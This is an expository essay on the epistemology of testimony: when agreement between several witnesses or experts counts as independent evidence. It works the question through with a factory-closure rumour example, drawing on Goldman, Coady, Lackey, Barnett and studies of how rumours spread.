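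Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the proof does not apply when the witnesses also agree on incidental details. This seems right for rumours. Two colleagues may be so gloomy that their predictions of closure are no evidence for it, but if both mention the same surveyor measuring the loading bay, they have probably both seen something.

Huemer later withdrew his objection, arguing in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that conditional independence is a stronger condition than BonJour needs. Suppose each colleague passes on the rumour half the time whether or not the factory is closing, but both do so in 40% of closing factories and only 25% of the others. Either report alone is worthless, but the two together have a likelihood ratio of 1.6. However, both colleagues would also be silent in 40% of closing factories and 25% of the others,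 so their joint silence would support the rumour as strongly as their joint agreement. Huemer avoids this problem by redefining a worthless witness as one whose report makes no difference when the other witness fails to back it up.

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, replaces probability with ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard that scores hypotheses by how well they fit together with the evidence as explanations. When one witness of unknown reliability makes a report, "truthful" and "misleading" explain it equally well and get the same score. Poston finds that "truthful" scores higher once two witnesses with no observed contact agree. The score does not measure how often witnesses of this kind are right, so it cannot replace a likelihood ratio. But the case Poston models is realistic, because a listener seldom knows that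 a colleague's word is worthless and more often has no idea how reliable it is.

### Stories too odd not to be true

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a model for sources whose reliability is uncertain, which Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) explain in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*. The listener starts with some probability that a source is reliable. A reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one reports at random, regardless of the truth. Each report changes what the listener believes about both the claim and the source's reliability.

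The factory figures fit this model if the coin is a weighted one. Say there is a 45% chance that a colleague is reliable, so that she passes on the rumour if the factory is closing and not otherwise. If she is unreliable, she passes it on about 27% of the time in either case. Together these give the familiar 0.6 and 0.15. The probability of closure is therefore the same as before, but the listener can now also work out how far to trust the first colleague:

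| Reports received | Probability of closure | Probability that the first colleague is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 45% |
| One | 31% | 23% |
| Two | 64% | 48% |
| Three | 88% | 66% |

The listener trusts the first colleague less once she reports the closure, because closure was unlikely and a reliable colleague would probably have had no such news. As others independently say the same, the listener has reason to think she was right after all. In experiments by Madsen et al., people's trust in sources likewise fell after one report of something unlikely and recovered as further sources agreed. The calculation assumes that each colleague's reliability is independent of the others'. If they all share one uncertain reliability, their agreement is weaker evidence.

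In this example, a less likely closure would still have been harder to establish. If the prior were 1% instead of 10%, three reports would bring the listener to 39%, not 88%. Yet when several independent witnesses tell the same strange story, people sometimes find it more convincing than a more plausible one because it is strange. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

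This can be sound reasoning if a false witness would be unlikely to hit on the strange story. Suppose that each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one picks at random from the possible answers, all of which are equally likely to be right. As the number of possible answers grows, each answer becomes less probable in advance. The results are as follows:

| Possible answers | Probability of the named answer after one witness | After two who agree | Probability that each witness is reliable after they agree |
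|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 55% | 93% | 85% |
| 100 | 51% | 99% | 98% |

An answer that was less probable beforehand is less credible when one witness reports it, but more credible when two independent witnesses do. Two unreliable witnesses will often agree if there are only two possible answers, but will seldom pick the same one out of a hundred. Agreement on one answer out of a hundred therefore shows that the witnesses are probably reliable, and this more than makes up for the answer's low prior probability.

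If two colleagues with separate sources name the same obscure buyer for the factory site, their agreement supports the rumour more than it would if both predicted closure, because closure is the obvious false story in a nervous workforce. But strangeness alone doesn't make agreement strong evidence, since a scandal about the owner might be improbable and still be what several resentful employees would invent.

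### Many witnesses to an improbable event

The philosopher David Hume held that testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Charles Babbage argued against Hume in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could meet this test for any miracle, provided they tell the truth more often than not. If enough of them agreed, their report would be less likely to be false than the miracle was to happen.

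Earman makes the argument precise with a version of the formula for n witnesses. The effect of adding witnesses depends on how p, the probability that a witness reports the event if it happened, compares with q, the probability that a witness reports it if it didn't. If p equals q, more witnesses make no difference. If p is less than q, each new witness makes the event less credible. If p is even slightly greater than q, and this advantage stays the same from one witness to the next, enough witnesses can bring the event's probability as close to 1 as anyone likes.

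With the factory's likelihood ratio of 4, ten independent witnesses are enough to make an event with odds of one in a million slightly more likely than not. Even very unreliable witnesses can be enough if there are more of them. If each would report the event 90% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it did not, 35 independent witnesses would also make it more likely than not.

Earman suggests that writers on testimony have tended to miss this because of an assumption in Laplace's formula for several witnesses. Laplace seems to have set q equal to 1 − p, so a witness who reports a true event 60% of the time must report a false one 40% of the time. On that assumption, agreement helps only if p is above one half. The tight-lipped colleague, who rarely passes on even a true rumour, would then count as an unreliable source, although her report quadruples the odds.

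Adding witnesses does not always lead to certainty, even if each one helps. Earman notes that, for certainty, the likelihood ratios must not approach 1 too quickly. For example, the best-informed people in a factory may speak first, followed by others who know less and less. If their ratios were 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, with the excess over 1 halving each time, even infinitely many colleagues would multiply the odds by less than 5. The listener who started at 10% would stay below 35%.

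Witnesses may also report different events. One employee may say that this factory will close and another that its sister plant will. Earman shows that the two reports together can make at least one closure more likely than either report would alone. This holds if the witnesses are independent, each is more likely to report a closure if it is real, and one closure makes the other more likely. But as reports accumulate, they lead to certainty under much stricter conditions when they describe different events than when they describe the same one.

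Hume said philosophers should accept that the whole earth was dark for eight days in 1600 if writers in every language and travellers from every country reported it. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had risen from the dead, even if her physicians, the whole court and Parliament all said so. Babbage's argument does not support rejecting the second story regardless of the number of witnesses. However, it assumes that the witnesses are independent, and people at one court have many chances to talk to each other and many interests in common.

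Independence matters more as the number of witnesses grows. If the factory is not closing, the chance that ten colleagues would all separately pass on the rumour is 0.15 to the power of ten, or about 6 in a billion. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a single prank fooled all ten would be more than a hundred times greater.

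## Deciding whether a second report adds anything

The listener's probability that the factory would close rose from 31% after one colleague's report to 64% after a second colleague, who had a separate source, said the same. If the second colleague was only repeating what the first had told her, the probability should have stayed at 31%. Many cases are less clear. The second colleague may have heard the story from the first and then checked it, or believed it because she trusts the first colleague's judgement, or drawn the same conclusion from the same notice on the wall. Philosophers disagree about which of these reports deserve any weight, and much of their debate starts from an argument Goldman published in 2001.

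### The guru and his followers

Goldman considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the subject herself. She might count heads and side with the expert who has more colleagues in agreement. But suppose one expert is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, simply because he believes it. Once she knows his view, she can predict theirs, so she learns nothing new by polling a thousand of them. The same is true when many people take their opinions from a small elite. Goldman's other example is the rumour, mentioned earlier, that several people repeat uncritically.

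One objection is that additional people spreading a rumour unsurprisingly add nothing, because they have no proven reliability, but an expert with a good record should add something. Goldman mentions a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner that gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. In that model, each follower would move the layperson a little closer to the guru's view.

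But a follower who believes everything the guru believes is exactly as reliable as the guru. If the guru is right nine times in ten, so is the follower. So low reliability cannot be why the follower's agreement is worthless. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to explain the reason.

Let H be the claim, X the first person's belief in it and Y the second person's. The likelihood ratio for the first belief alone is

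**P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)**

and for the two together it is

**P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H)**

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given that the first has happened. The ratio for two believers can therefore be split into two parts:

**[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not-H)]**

The left-hand bracket is the ratio for the first person alone, and the right-hand bracket is what the second person adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1. Their ratio is therefore also 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence.

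A second report can also add nothing when the follower doesn't always repeat the first. Suppose the second colleague at the factory hears the rumour only from the first, and repeats it to the listener 80% of the time, whether or not it is true. In 1,000 factories, the first colleague tells the rumour in 60 of the 100 that are closing and 135 of the 900 that are not. The second repeats it in 48 of those 60 and 108 of those 135. The listener therefore hears both reports in 156 factories, of which 48, or 31%, are closing, the same share as after one report. If the second colleague repeated the rumour only 40% of the time, she would do so in 24 factories that are closing and 54 that are not, and the share would still be 31%.

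Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of the first. Her report is worthless because she is as likely to agree with the first colleague when the rumour is false as when it is true. How often she agrees doesn't matter. A colleague with her own separate source would back up the first only about 29% of the time, compared with 80% for the reflector, but her agreement would raise the listener's confidence in the rumour to 64%.

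### What the second colleague must have done

For a second opinion to count in favour of a claim, the right-hand bracket has to be greater than 1. This is Goldman's condition:

**P(Y | X, H) > P(Y | X, not-H)**

In the factory, this means that once the first colleague has told the rumour, the second must be more likely to tell it if the factory is closing than if it is not, but she doesn't have to be fully independent of the first.

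Goldman describes two ways of meeting the condition. One is for the second person to reach the claim without relying on the first, as when two people each witness an event or two scientists run separate experiments. One witness may misperceive the event while the other sees it correctly. At the factory, the first colleague might have misread a letter about the lease, but that mistake would not affect a second colleague who had seen the order book.

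The other way a second report can add something is for the second person to hear the claim from the first but check it before agreeing. She might listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections he never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. Suppose the second colleague hears the rumour from the first and phones a friend at a supplier before repeating it. If the factory is closing, she ends up telling the listener 80% of the time. If it is not, the friend often corrects her, and she tells the listener only 40% of the time. Her report then has a likelihood ratio of 2. The first colleague's report, with a ratio of 4, had already raised the listener's probability to 31%, and hers raises it to 47%. Her report adds evidence even though she would not have thought to ask about a closure if the first colleague hadn't mentioned one.

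Her check could also have counted against the rumour. If the listener knew that she had heard the rumour, made the call and then decided not to repeat it, the probability of closure would fall from 31% to 13%. If the reflector didn't repeat the rumour, the probability would stay at 31%. In general, a report can raise the probability of a claim only if its absence would have lowered it.

Goldman also considers disputes in which both sides have supporters. The layperson then has to ask how reliable the members of each group are and how far they depend on one another, and the smaller group may carry more weight. Assuming that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do, Goldman would not tell a novice to prefer the creationists even if they were more numerous. In the factory example, suppose five people who sat at the driver's table say it will close, while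 two people with separate sources say it will not. If the five are only repeating the driver's guess, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, together they multiply the odds of closure by 4. If each denial is three times as likely when the factory is staying open as when it is closing, the two denials divide the odds by 9. The probability of closure falls from 10% to about 5%, even though five of the seven people predict it.

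### May the listener presume independence?

Usually the listener doesn't know how the second colleague got the story. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that independence could then be the default. He held that someone who doesn't know whether a further factor affects a probability may treat it as irrelevant until there is a reason to think otherwise. The listener could therefore assume that, if the closure is real, the first colleague's report doesn't affect the chance that the second would report it, and give weight to the number of colleagues reporting it.

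Goldman replied that this is not a reasonable starting point, even for experts. Two people who work in the same field may never have influenced each other, but extremely often a third expert has influenced both, directly or indirectly. A layperson can know this about experts in general without knowing anything about the two in question. Goldman is more willing to presume at least partial independence among scientists, because a layperson may have reason to expect them to criticise one another's views.

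Goldman's reply is stronger for rumours than for experts. Rumours pass from person to person, so two workmates who tell the same one may well have got it from a shared source. Pollock's assumption, as Goldman reports it, also covers only the case in which the claim is true. To multiply the ratios, the listener would need to assume the same about false claims, where it is hardest to believe. Two colleagues could easily find out about a real closure separately, since it would leave traces in several departments. If no closure is planned, there are no such traces, and the most likely reason for both to predict one is that somebody started a story. The default assumption is more plausible for people with little contact, such as a machinist at the factory and a clerk in the town's planning office.

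### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) denies that what he calls the non-independence principle is true in general. According to this principle, a listener who knows that several people's opinions depend entirely on one another should never count more than one of them. Coady agrees with Goldman that going by how many people hold an opinion is often a bad idea, but thinks Goldman's proof of the principle depends on an illegitimate assumption.

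Alves and Posselt explain Coady's objection to Goldman in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of this dispute. Coady thinks Goldman treats the probabilities as constant while the second opinion comes in. But these probabilities measure how far it is rational to believe something on the evidence so far. Learning that a second person agrees with the first may give the listener a reason to think better of the first person's judgement, and so to trust what that person said more.

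In Coady's example, someone hears a meteorologist predict a cold day, then finds that several sensible people who know the meteorologist's record believe the forecast. These people have not looked at a weather map and would have believed a wrong forecast just as readily, but they may be good judges of meteorologists while being bad at meteorology. Coady calls this ability to recognise experts *meta-expertise*. Using their own judgement about the weather might even make their opinion worth less.

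Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and describes how it applies to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of its human causes from a few colleagues, they are well placed to tell which colleagues know what they are talking about. A layperson would still have a reason to accept those colleagues' claims over the dissenters', because most climate scientists did.

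The factory figures can show how much this might be worth. In the previous section's model of uncertain reliability, there is a 45% chance that the first colleague is reliable, and so reports only real closures, and a 15% chance that she is unreliable and tells the rumour regardless. Now add a second colleague who has worked beside her for years. The second colleague has no information about the firm's plans, but she repeats 80% of what the first tells her if the first is reliable and only 40% if she is not. The chance that the listener hears the rumour from both is then:

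If the factory is closing: (0.45 × 0.8) + (0.15 × 0.4) = 0.42

If it is not: 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06

Together, the two reports have a likelihood ratio of 7, compared with 4 for the first colleague's report alone, and the listener's probability rises from 31% to 44%. Coady is therefore right that someone who merely defers can add weight.

This example is still consistent with Goldman's proof. Given that the first colleague has told the rumour, the second repeats it 70% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false, so she meets Goldman's condition. She does so by telling reliable people from unreliable ones, without examining the rumour itself. A listener could easily misapply the proof here, because a colleague who never checks a story may look like a non-discriminating reflector. The listener also has to ask whether she is selective about whose stories she repeats. A listener who already knew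 whether the first colleague was reliable would learn nothing from the second.

How often this happens with rumours is another matter. If people in the canteen repeat the driver's guess because it frightens them, and would have repeated it from anybody, their repetition doesn't vouch for the driver. (Coady also draws conclusions about rumours that survive wide circulation, which raise further issues.)

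### The copied exam

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady. She argued that one person's opinion can rest completely on another's and still add support, if the first person relied on the second in the right way. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* defends the usual view against her with an example about a logic exam. You don't know the answer to a question, so you look at the papers of three classmates who are about equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the opposite one. Going with Beth and Chad seems sensible until you remember seeing Chad copy from Beth.

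Lackey replies that such cases leave out how Chad copied. If he thought about whether Beth was a good source, watched for signs that she might be wrong and compared her answer with what he already believed, then his reliance on her is what Lackey calls *autonomous*, and his agreement adds some support. Alves and Posselt give the example of a food analyst who was absent when her colleagues tested a suspect pizza, and who takes one colleague's word that it contained gluten. She knows that this colleague is good at the work, and she would have hesitated if the result had conflicted with what she knew about such tests. According to Lackey, the analyst also takes responsibility for the claim when she asserts it herself.

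Reliance is *non-autonomous* if Chad would have copied anything Beth wrote, much as a very young child accepts whatever its parents say. Lackey accepts that his agreement is then worthless. But she doesn't think this supports a general rule about dependent opinions, because the rule is about people who are equals as thinkers, and somebody who copies blindly is too irrational to be Beth's equal.

Barnett points out that this depends on whether "equal" means equally rational or equally accurate. A maths student who regularly makes two mistakes that cancel out may get the same marks as one who makes none. Similarly, Chad, who copies blindly, is less rational than Beth but is right exactly as often. If "equal" means equally accurate, then Chad is Beth's equal, but his answer still adds nothing, and something like the rule is needed to explain why.

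In Barnett's other case, nobody is irrational and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn tells a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people go by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn judges a particular chicken to be female, and everyone else judges it to be male. An onlooker should think male and female equally likely, because one of the methods has failed on this chicken and nothing suggests which. Without Dawn's judgement, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million people have used the strut method.

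The million may have learned the method separately and never have met, so none of them relies on another, autonomously or otherwise. They are still non-discriminating reflectors of one another in Goldman's sense, because once one has judged the chicken to be male, the rest are certain to agree, whatever sex it is. Similarly, if the company that runs the canteen's vending machines takes them away one morning, fifty people may separately conclude that the factory is closing. If they all saw the same thing and would all draw the same conclusion from it, their fifty opinions are no better evidence of a closure than one of them would be.

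Given the chicken example, it is hard to deny that some opinions add nothing, even when everyone who holds them is sensible. But Lackey's examples are still good evidence that a person who relies on someone else can add something. Both can be true if, roughly as Barnett proposes, how much a second opinion adds depends on how much it could have differed from the first.

### Could the listener have predicted it?

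According to Barnett, a second person's opinion is completely dependent on a first person's if someone who knew the situation could have been certain in advance that the second person would hold it, given that the first did. "In advance" means setting aside what the second person actually thought, since anyone can be certain of that afterwards. A completely dependent opinion adds nothing to the first, whether the two match because of copying, a shared method or anything else.

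This account gives sensible results for the exam. If Chad checks Beth's answers but has never been known to change one, his checking makes no difference to an onlooker, but it does if he would correct half of her mistakes. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad never spoils a right answer. Out of twelve questions, she gets ten right, and he corrects one of her two mistakes. They agree on eleven answers, of which ten are right, so their agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 83% to 91%.

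In a harder case, Chad doesn't check the answer but decides whether Beth is reliable enough to copy. If the onlooker doesn't know what he decided, seeing the same answer on his paper is evidence that he thinks she is reliable, and this supports the answer. But if the onlooker already knows that Chad judged Beth to be reliable, his copied answer adds nothing. His judgement is some evidence for her answer, but it would be the same evidence if he had missed the exam. The same applies to Coady's followers. If the listener already knows that the second colleague trusts the first one's word, hearing her repeat a story from the first gives no new reason to believe it.

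Unpredictability alone, however, doesn't make a second opinion informative. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die before each question, copies Beth unless he rolls a six, and writes the opposite of her answer if he does. Nobody can be certain what he will write, and he is right more often than not. But someone who has seen Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Barnett's explanation is that Chad's opinion depends partly on Beth's and partly on a die, which is an unreliable source. Goldman's condition gives the result more directly, because the die is as likely to make Chad agree with a wrong answer as with a right one. So the listener should look for a second person who is more likely to disagree with the first when the first is wrong.

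Barnett notes that the die case is asymmetrical. Chad's answer adds nothing for someone who has seen Beth's, but Beth's is still useful to someone who has seen only Chad's, just as an original document can be useful to someone who has seen a photocopy. The same is true in the earlier retelling example. The second colleague's second-hand report alone took the probability to 23%, and it rises to 31% if the first colleague then confirms that she told the story. If the listener had heard from the first colleague first, the probability would already have been 31%, and the second colleague's report would not have changed it.

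An opinion can also depend on a group without depending on any one member. If someone asks three friends who have worked separately and adopts the majority's answer, she may well be right more often than any of them, but her opinion adds nothing for a listener who has already heard all three. The same may be true of an office manager who asks everyone what they have heard and then announces that the factory is closing. She is an excellent person to ask first, but she adds very little for a listener who has already spoken to everyone.

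Dependence can even make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett shows that agreement between two reliable people is worth more than agreement between two independent people if the reliable pair tend to contradict each other, or are good at such different things that they rarely make the same mistake. If the shop steward and the production manager, who usually disagree, both say that the factory will close, the listener might reasonably give their agreement more weight.

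### Does thinking for oneself make agreement stronger?

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when the experts are autonomous. An expert is autonomous about a claim to the extent that what other experts accept doesn't directly influence what she accepts. She may listen to their evidence and arguments, as long as she weighs these for herself. Her autonomy benefits people who consult several experts. Dellsén doesn't suggest that it makes the expert herself more likely to be right, since she would do just as well by trusting equally good colleagues.

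Dellsén argues that an expert can rationally leave her colleagues' views out of the expert opinion she puts forward, because that opinion can differ from what she believes, all things considered. A doctor who gives a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, whatever she privately believes after considering both opinions.

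Dellsén also offers a proof. The dependence within a group is the probability that all its members accept a claim, divided by the product of their separate probabilities of accepting it. Dellsén compares two groups of experts that differ in dependence. Each expert has a counterpart in the other group who is equally likely to accept the claim, and the two groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true. The more dependent group therefore agrees more often overall, and all the extra agreement must be on falsehoods, so its agreement is weaker evidence.

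Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that the result comes from assuming that the groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true. Dellsén presents this assumption as a way of keeping the groups' expertise equal, but it seems just as fair to assume instead that they are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is false. The more dependent group's extra agreement would then all be on truths, and that group would be the better guide.

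The factory gives an example of each. In all three pairs below, each colleague on her own would tell the rumour in 60 of the 100 factories that are closing and 135 of the 900 that are not:

| Pair of colleagues | Closing factories where both tell it | Other factories where both tell it | Probability of closure if both tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| Dependent, with more agreement on false rumours | 36 | 60 | 38% |
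| Dependent, with more agreement on true rumours | 50 | 20 | 71% |

Wright describes how the last row, which may look odd, could come about. Two experts who know different things may be able to rule out the alternatives to a hypothesis only by talking to each other, and then both accept it. At the factory, one colleague may know that orders have stopped and another that the landlord is showing people round the building. Neither fact means much alone, but once the two have talked, both may have good reason to say that the factory is closing.

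So Wright concludes that no purely formal proof can show that autonomous experts are more reliable as a group, because that depends on how they reason. Wright still values autonomy, because a group that examines a claim from more critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake, and an expert who simply gives in to a colleague no longer contributes her own viewpoint. This argument works only if the experts differ. Wright compares ten identical experts who each decide alone to one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. The strut-watchers are an extreme case, since they are perfectly autonomous but their agreement is still worth only one opinion.

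When two colleagues report the same rumour, the listener needs to know whether talking to each other made them more likely to catch a mistake or to share one. The second report can still add something if they talked, and knowing that they made up their own minds is not enough to judge whether it does.

### If the first source had been wrong

This dispute leads to a practical test that each side can accept, which is whether the second person would have said something different, or nothing, if the first source had been wrong. A colleague who passes on everything she hears would have said the same thing. One who phoned the supplier might not have, and neither might one who repeats stories only from people she has found to be careful. The fifty people who saw the vending machines being taken away would all have made the same mistake.

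A second source's report adds evidence if she would be less likely to tell the story if it were false than if it were true, even if she wouldn't always catch a mistake. Someone who repeats stories at random also stays silent sometimes, but just as often about true stories as false ones, so her report adds no evidence.

Whether a second report adds anything depends on which mistake the listener is worried about. If two colleagues have both read the letter about the lease, the second protects the listener if the first misread it, but not if the letter was only the landlord's opening move in a rent negotiation. To guard against that, the listener needs someone who knows about the firm's plans from another source. If the first colleague is careful and the letter is ambiguous, a second reader adds little.

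Whether a source is independent also depends on the particular statement. Barnett imagines a version of Chad who copies Beth's answer when she has marked herself as very sure of it, and otherwise works the problem out himself. He depends on her for only some of his answers, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all as copies. Similarly, a colleague may have heard in the canteen about the closure but know from her own work that the firm has stopped ordering materials beyond June.

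When one person has persuaded another, Barnett suggests asking how likely the second person was to be persuaded by a good argument, and how likely by a bad one. If the first person is so forceful that people generally end up agreeing with her, their agreement adds little evidence that she is right, even if each of them sincerely feels convinced.

The listener can ask the second colleague about some of this directly. "What would you have thought if she hadn't told you?" is a way to get something like a doctor's second opinion. "Did you ask anyone before you told me?" may reveal that the colleague checked the story. The listener can also ask whether she has ever doubted a story from the same person and so not repeated it. If she can't remember doing so, she may be repeating whatever she hears.

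## Tracing reports back to their origins

When there are only two reports, a few questions to the second colleague may settle whether hers adds anything. With five or ten, the listener also needs a written record, because the reports may be linked through people the listener has never met. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the reports, noting who made each one, when, and in what words.
2. Ask each source how she knows. If she heard it from someone else, ask that person too, and carry on until somebody describes a thing they saw, worked out or made up.
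3. Draw an arrow from each person or document to everyone who got the story there.
4. Count the points where the arrows start. These are the origins.

Suppose the listener has heard about the closure from a machinist, a storeman, a receptionist, a local news site and a clerk in accounts. After some asking around, the drawing looks like this:

```
driver's guess    → machinist → listener
driver's guess    → storeman → listener
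                    storeman → receptionist → listener
                               receptionist → news site → listener
landlord's letter → clerk in accounts → listener
```

The listener hears five reports, but they trace back to only two origins, the driver's guess and the landlord's letter. Five independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would raise the probability of closure from 10% to 99%. If the guess and the letter each have a ratio of 4, and the people who repeat them add no checks of their own, the probability rises only to 64%.

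Dates help to show which report may have come from the other. If the news site published its story on Monday and the receptionist first mentioned the closure on Tuesday, she may have read it there. The listener still has to find out where the site got it.

Some sources won't say how they know, or can't remember. The listener should treat the origin of such a report as unknown and not count it as a new one. If the clerk won't say how she knows, there may be two origins or only one, and the probability of closure is between 31% and 64%.

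A source can also get her information from more than one place. The receptionist may have heard the driver's guess from the storeman and also booked a meeting between the managing director and a firm of liquidators. The booking is then a third origin, although the rest of what she says only repeats the driver's guess.

It isn't always obvious where to stop tracing. The driver may have guessed at a closure because he saw a surveyor in the yard, and the landlord who wrote the letter may have sent the surveyor. The sighting and the letter are still two observations, but both will mislead if the landlord was only bluffing to get a higher rent. It is therefore worth going one step further back to check whether one person could have caused all the original observations.

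### Three explanations for the same agreement

Suppose that three colleagues each say the factory will close in March. They may share evidence, such as a notice they have all read ordering a full stock count at the end of that month. They may have conferred, with one of them coming to this view and telling the other two. Or they may share a background, having all worked at another factory that closed in March, at the end of its financial year. Each may then have separately concluded that the same thing is happening again, one after noticing that overtime has stopped, another that nobody is mending the roof, and the third that there are no new apprentices.

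The listener hears the same three sentences in every case, but the three explanations make different predictions about what would have happened in other circumstances. These give the listener something to ask about:

| Form of dependence | What would have changed the reports | Question that may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | A different notice on the wall | "What did you see or read yourself?" |
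| Conferring | The first colleague keeping her view to herself | "Who had you talked to before you thought so?" |
| Shared background | A different working history | "Why does that mean the factory will close?" |

Shared evidence is usually the easiest to find, because people will often name the letter or notice they relied on, and the listener can check whether it is the same one. To judge whether conferring shaped their opinions, it helps to ask when each person first thought that the factory would close. If two colleagues talked only after each had made up her mind, even a long conversation explains neither opinion.

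A shared background is harder to detect. The three colleagues can truthfully say they never discussed the matter, and each can point to different evidence. The drawing would then show three separate origins, even though all three colleagues could be making the same mistake. The listener could describe the signs to someone with a different history, such as a manager who has seen firms cut overtime and recover. If that person doesn't expect a closure, the three may be agreeing because of where they used to work.

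Scientists face a similar choice when they can either repeat a measurement with the same instrument or use a different one. A fault in an instrument's design can affect both of its readings, so agreement between two instruments is stronger evidence if everything else is equal. But according to Pilditch and colleagues, Bovens and Hartmann showed that a second instrument is not always the better choice. Consistent readings from one instrument make it less likely that it is producing random noise.

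### When a claim comes back to the person who started it

In circular reporting, a claim seems confirmed because it reaches the same person twice, by different routes from one origin. The listener may have helped create the loop. Suppose the listener hears the driver's guess and asks the receptionist whether she knows anything about a closure. She mentions the question to a friend in sales, and a week later the friend tells the listener that people in the office are talking about a closure. The friend's report began with the listener's own question, though it sounds like news from another department.

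The drawing should therefore include the listener, with an arrow for every person the listener has asked. A question that doesn't supply the answer, such as "Have you heard anything about next year?", makes a loop less likely.

Organisations can also mistake their own reports for independent corroboration. For example, an intelligence service may pass a report to an ally, which uses it in an assessment that the first service then reads as confirmation. If the ally hides its sources, as allies often do, the first service may not recognise its own report.

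### Why people give the wrong source

A source may give a misleading answer to "How do you know?" without meaning to deceive. Altay and colleagues studied this in four experiments with 1,824 people in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Each participant imagined hearing a rumour from a friend, for example that a bear had escaped from the zoo or that a serial killer was in town.

Two of the experiments tested which sources people find convincing. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that the rumour was true. The average was 4.1 when the friend had heard it from another friend whose father was in a position to know, such as a zoo employee. It was 3.4 when the friend had heard it from just "a friend", and 3.3 when one more person came between the friend and the zoo employee. The differences were smaller in a repeat of the experiment, and one of them could have been chance, but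 both held up when the researchers combined the results.

In the other two experiments, participants typed what they would say to warn their best friend, who then asked how they knew. An accurate answer would usually have added a step to the chain of sources they had heard, since the story had now passed through another person, but most people didn't add it. Those who had heard that the source was "a friend, whose father is a cop" tended to give the same source, leaving out the friend who had told them.

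In the larger of these experiments, 232 participants mentioned a knowledgeable person, and 163 of them put that person exactly two steps away. Another 462 mentioned no such person, and 342 of them described a single step, such as "a friend told me".

The apparent length of the chain is therefore a poor guide to its real length. After ten retellings, a story may still seem to come from a friend's father. Two colleagues may also describe the same policeman as "my friend's father", each with a different friend in mind, and so appear to be citing two different policemen. The listener can sometimes clear this up by asking for the policeman's name. Asking only how they know is not enough, because the participants were asked that and still shortened the chain.

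In the same experiment, participants who heard a rumour that mentioned a knowledgeable person left that person out 36.5% of the time when they retold it. When the rumour they heard mentioned no such person, they invented one 3.1% of the time. If these rates stayed the same through ten retellings of a rumour that began with a policeman, about 8% of the final tellers would mention a knowledgeable source, but only about 1% would have received that source through an unbroken line. Most of the others would mention a source that someone made up after an earlier teller had dropped the policeman.

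Altay and colleagues also simulated what happens when people hear a rumour from several others. They estimated from the experiments that someone who hears a rumour credited to a knowledgeable friend of a friend credits the same kind of source 45% of the time when passing it on. If everyone hears the rumour from only one person, mentions of such a source die out. If everyone hears it from three or more, they survive, because each mention leads on average to more than one new mention (3 × 0.45 = 1.35). So when several people in a busy canteen cite a knowledgeable friend of a friend, there may be only one such person, or none.

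The participants were typing messages to an imaginary friend, and nobody pressed them for details. The results therefore show what people tend to say when asked casually, and a persistent questioner might recover more of the chain. The problem takes a different form online. The researchers point out that a repost of a repost on Twitter appears to come straight from the original. Readers can see the origin but not the people in between, so they can't tell who relied on whom.

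### How easily a second source appears

A listener who can't trace a rumour may settle for hearing it from two people who seem unconnected. Spivey (2017), in *Fake News and False Corroboration*, used a computer model to test how often listeners would hear a rumour from two such people when it had only one origin.

The model contains 100 people with random connections between them. One person starts a rumour. At each step, the program picks someone who knows it and has them tell a randomly chosen contact. No two people discuss it more than once. After 100 tellings, about 35 people had never heard the rumour and 39 had heard it once. The remaining 26 had heard it from at least two people and could easily have believed that they had independent confirmation.

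The share of people who heard the rumour from two or more others hardly changed when the average person had 67 contacts instead of 10. It depended on how much people talked, rising from about 10% with half as many tellings as people to about 60% with twice as many tellings as people.

Spivey then made the best-connected person a reporter who publishes anything she hears from two people. In the random networks, she published the false rumour between 35% and 58% of the time. Real social networks tend to be less even, with many people having few contacts and a few having a great many. In networks like these, she published it about 90% of the time. Most people in them had few contacts, and the reporter was almost always one of those contacts, so each telling had a reasonable chance of reaching her.

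Passing the reporter's test would then be weak evidence that a rumour is true. Even if every true rumour reached her from two people, true rumours would pass only about 1.1 times as often as false ones (the likelihood ratio). If a rumour already in circulation had a 10% chance of being true, passing the test would raise that to about 11%.

The result depends on some unfavourable assumptions. Nobody in the model doubts the rumour, loses interest in it or asks where it came from, and the reporter never compares her two sources. Every rumour also has a single origin, so the model can't show how often two sources share an origin in practice. But it does show that a well-connected person, who might seem the best placed to check a rumour, is also the most likely to hear it repeated by sources that share an origin.

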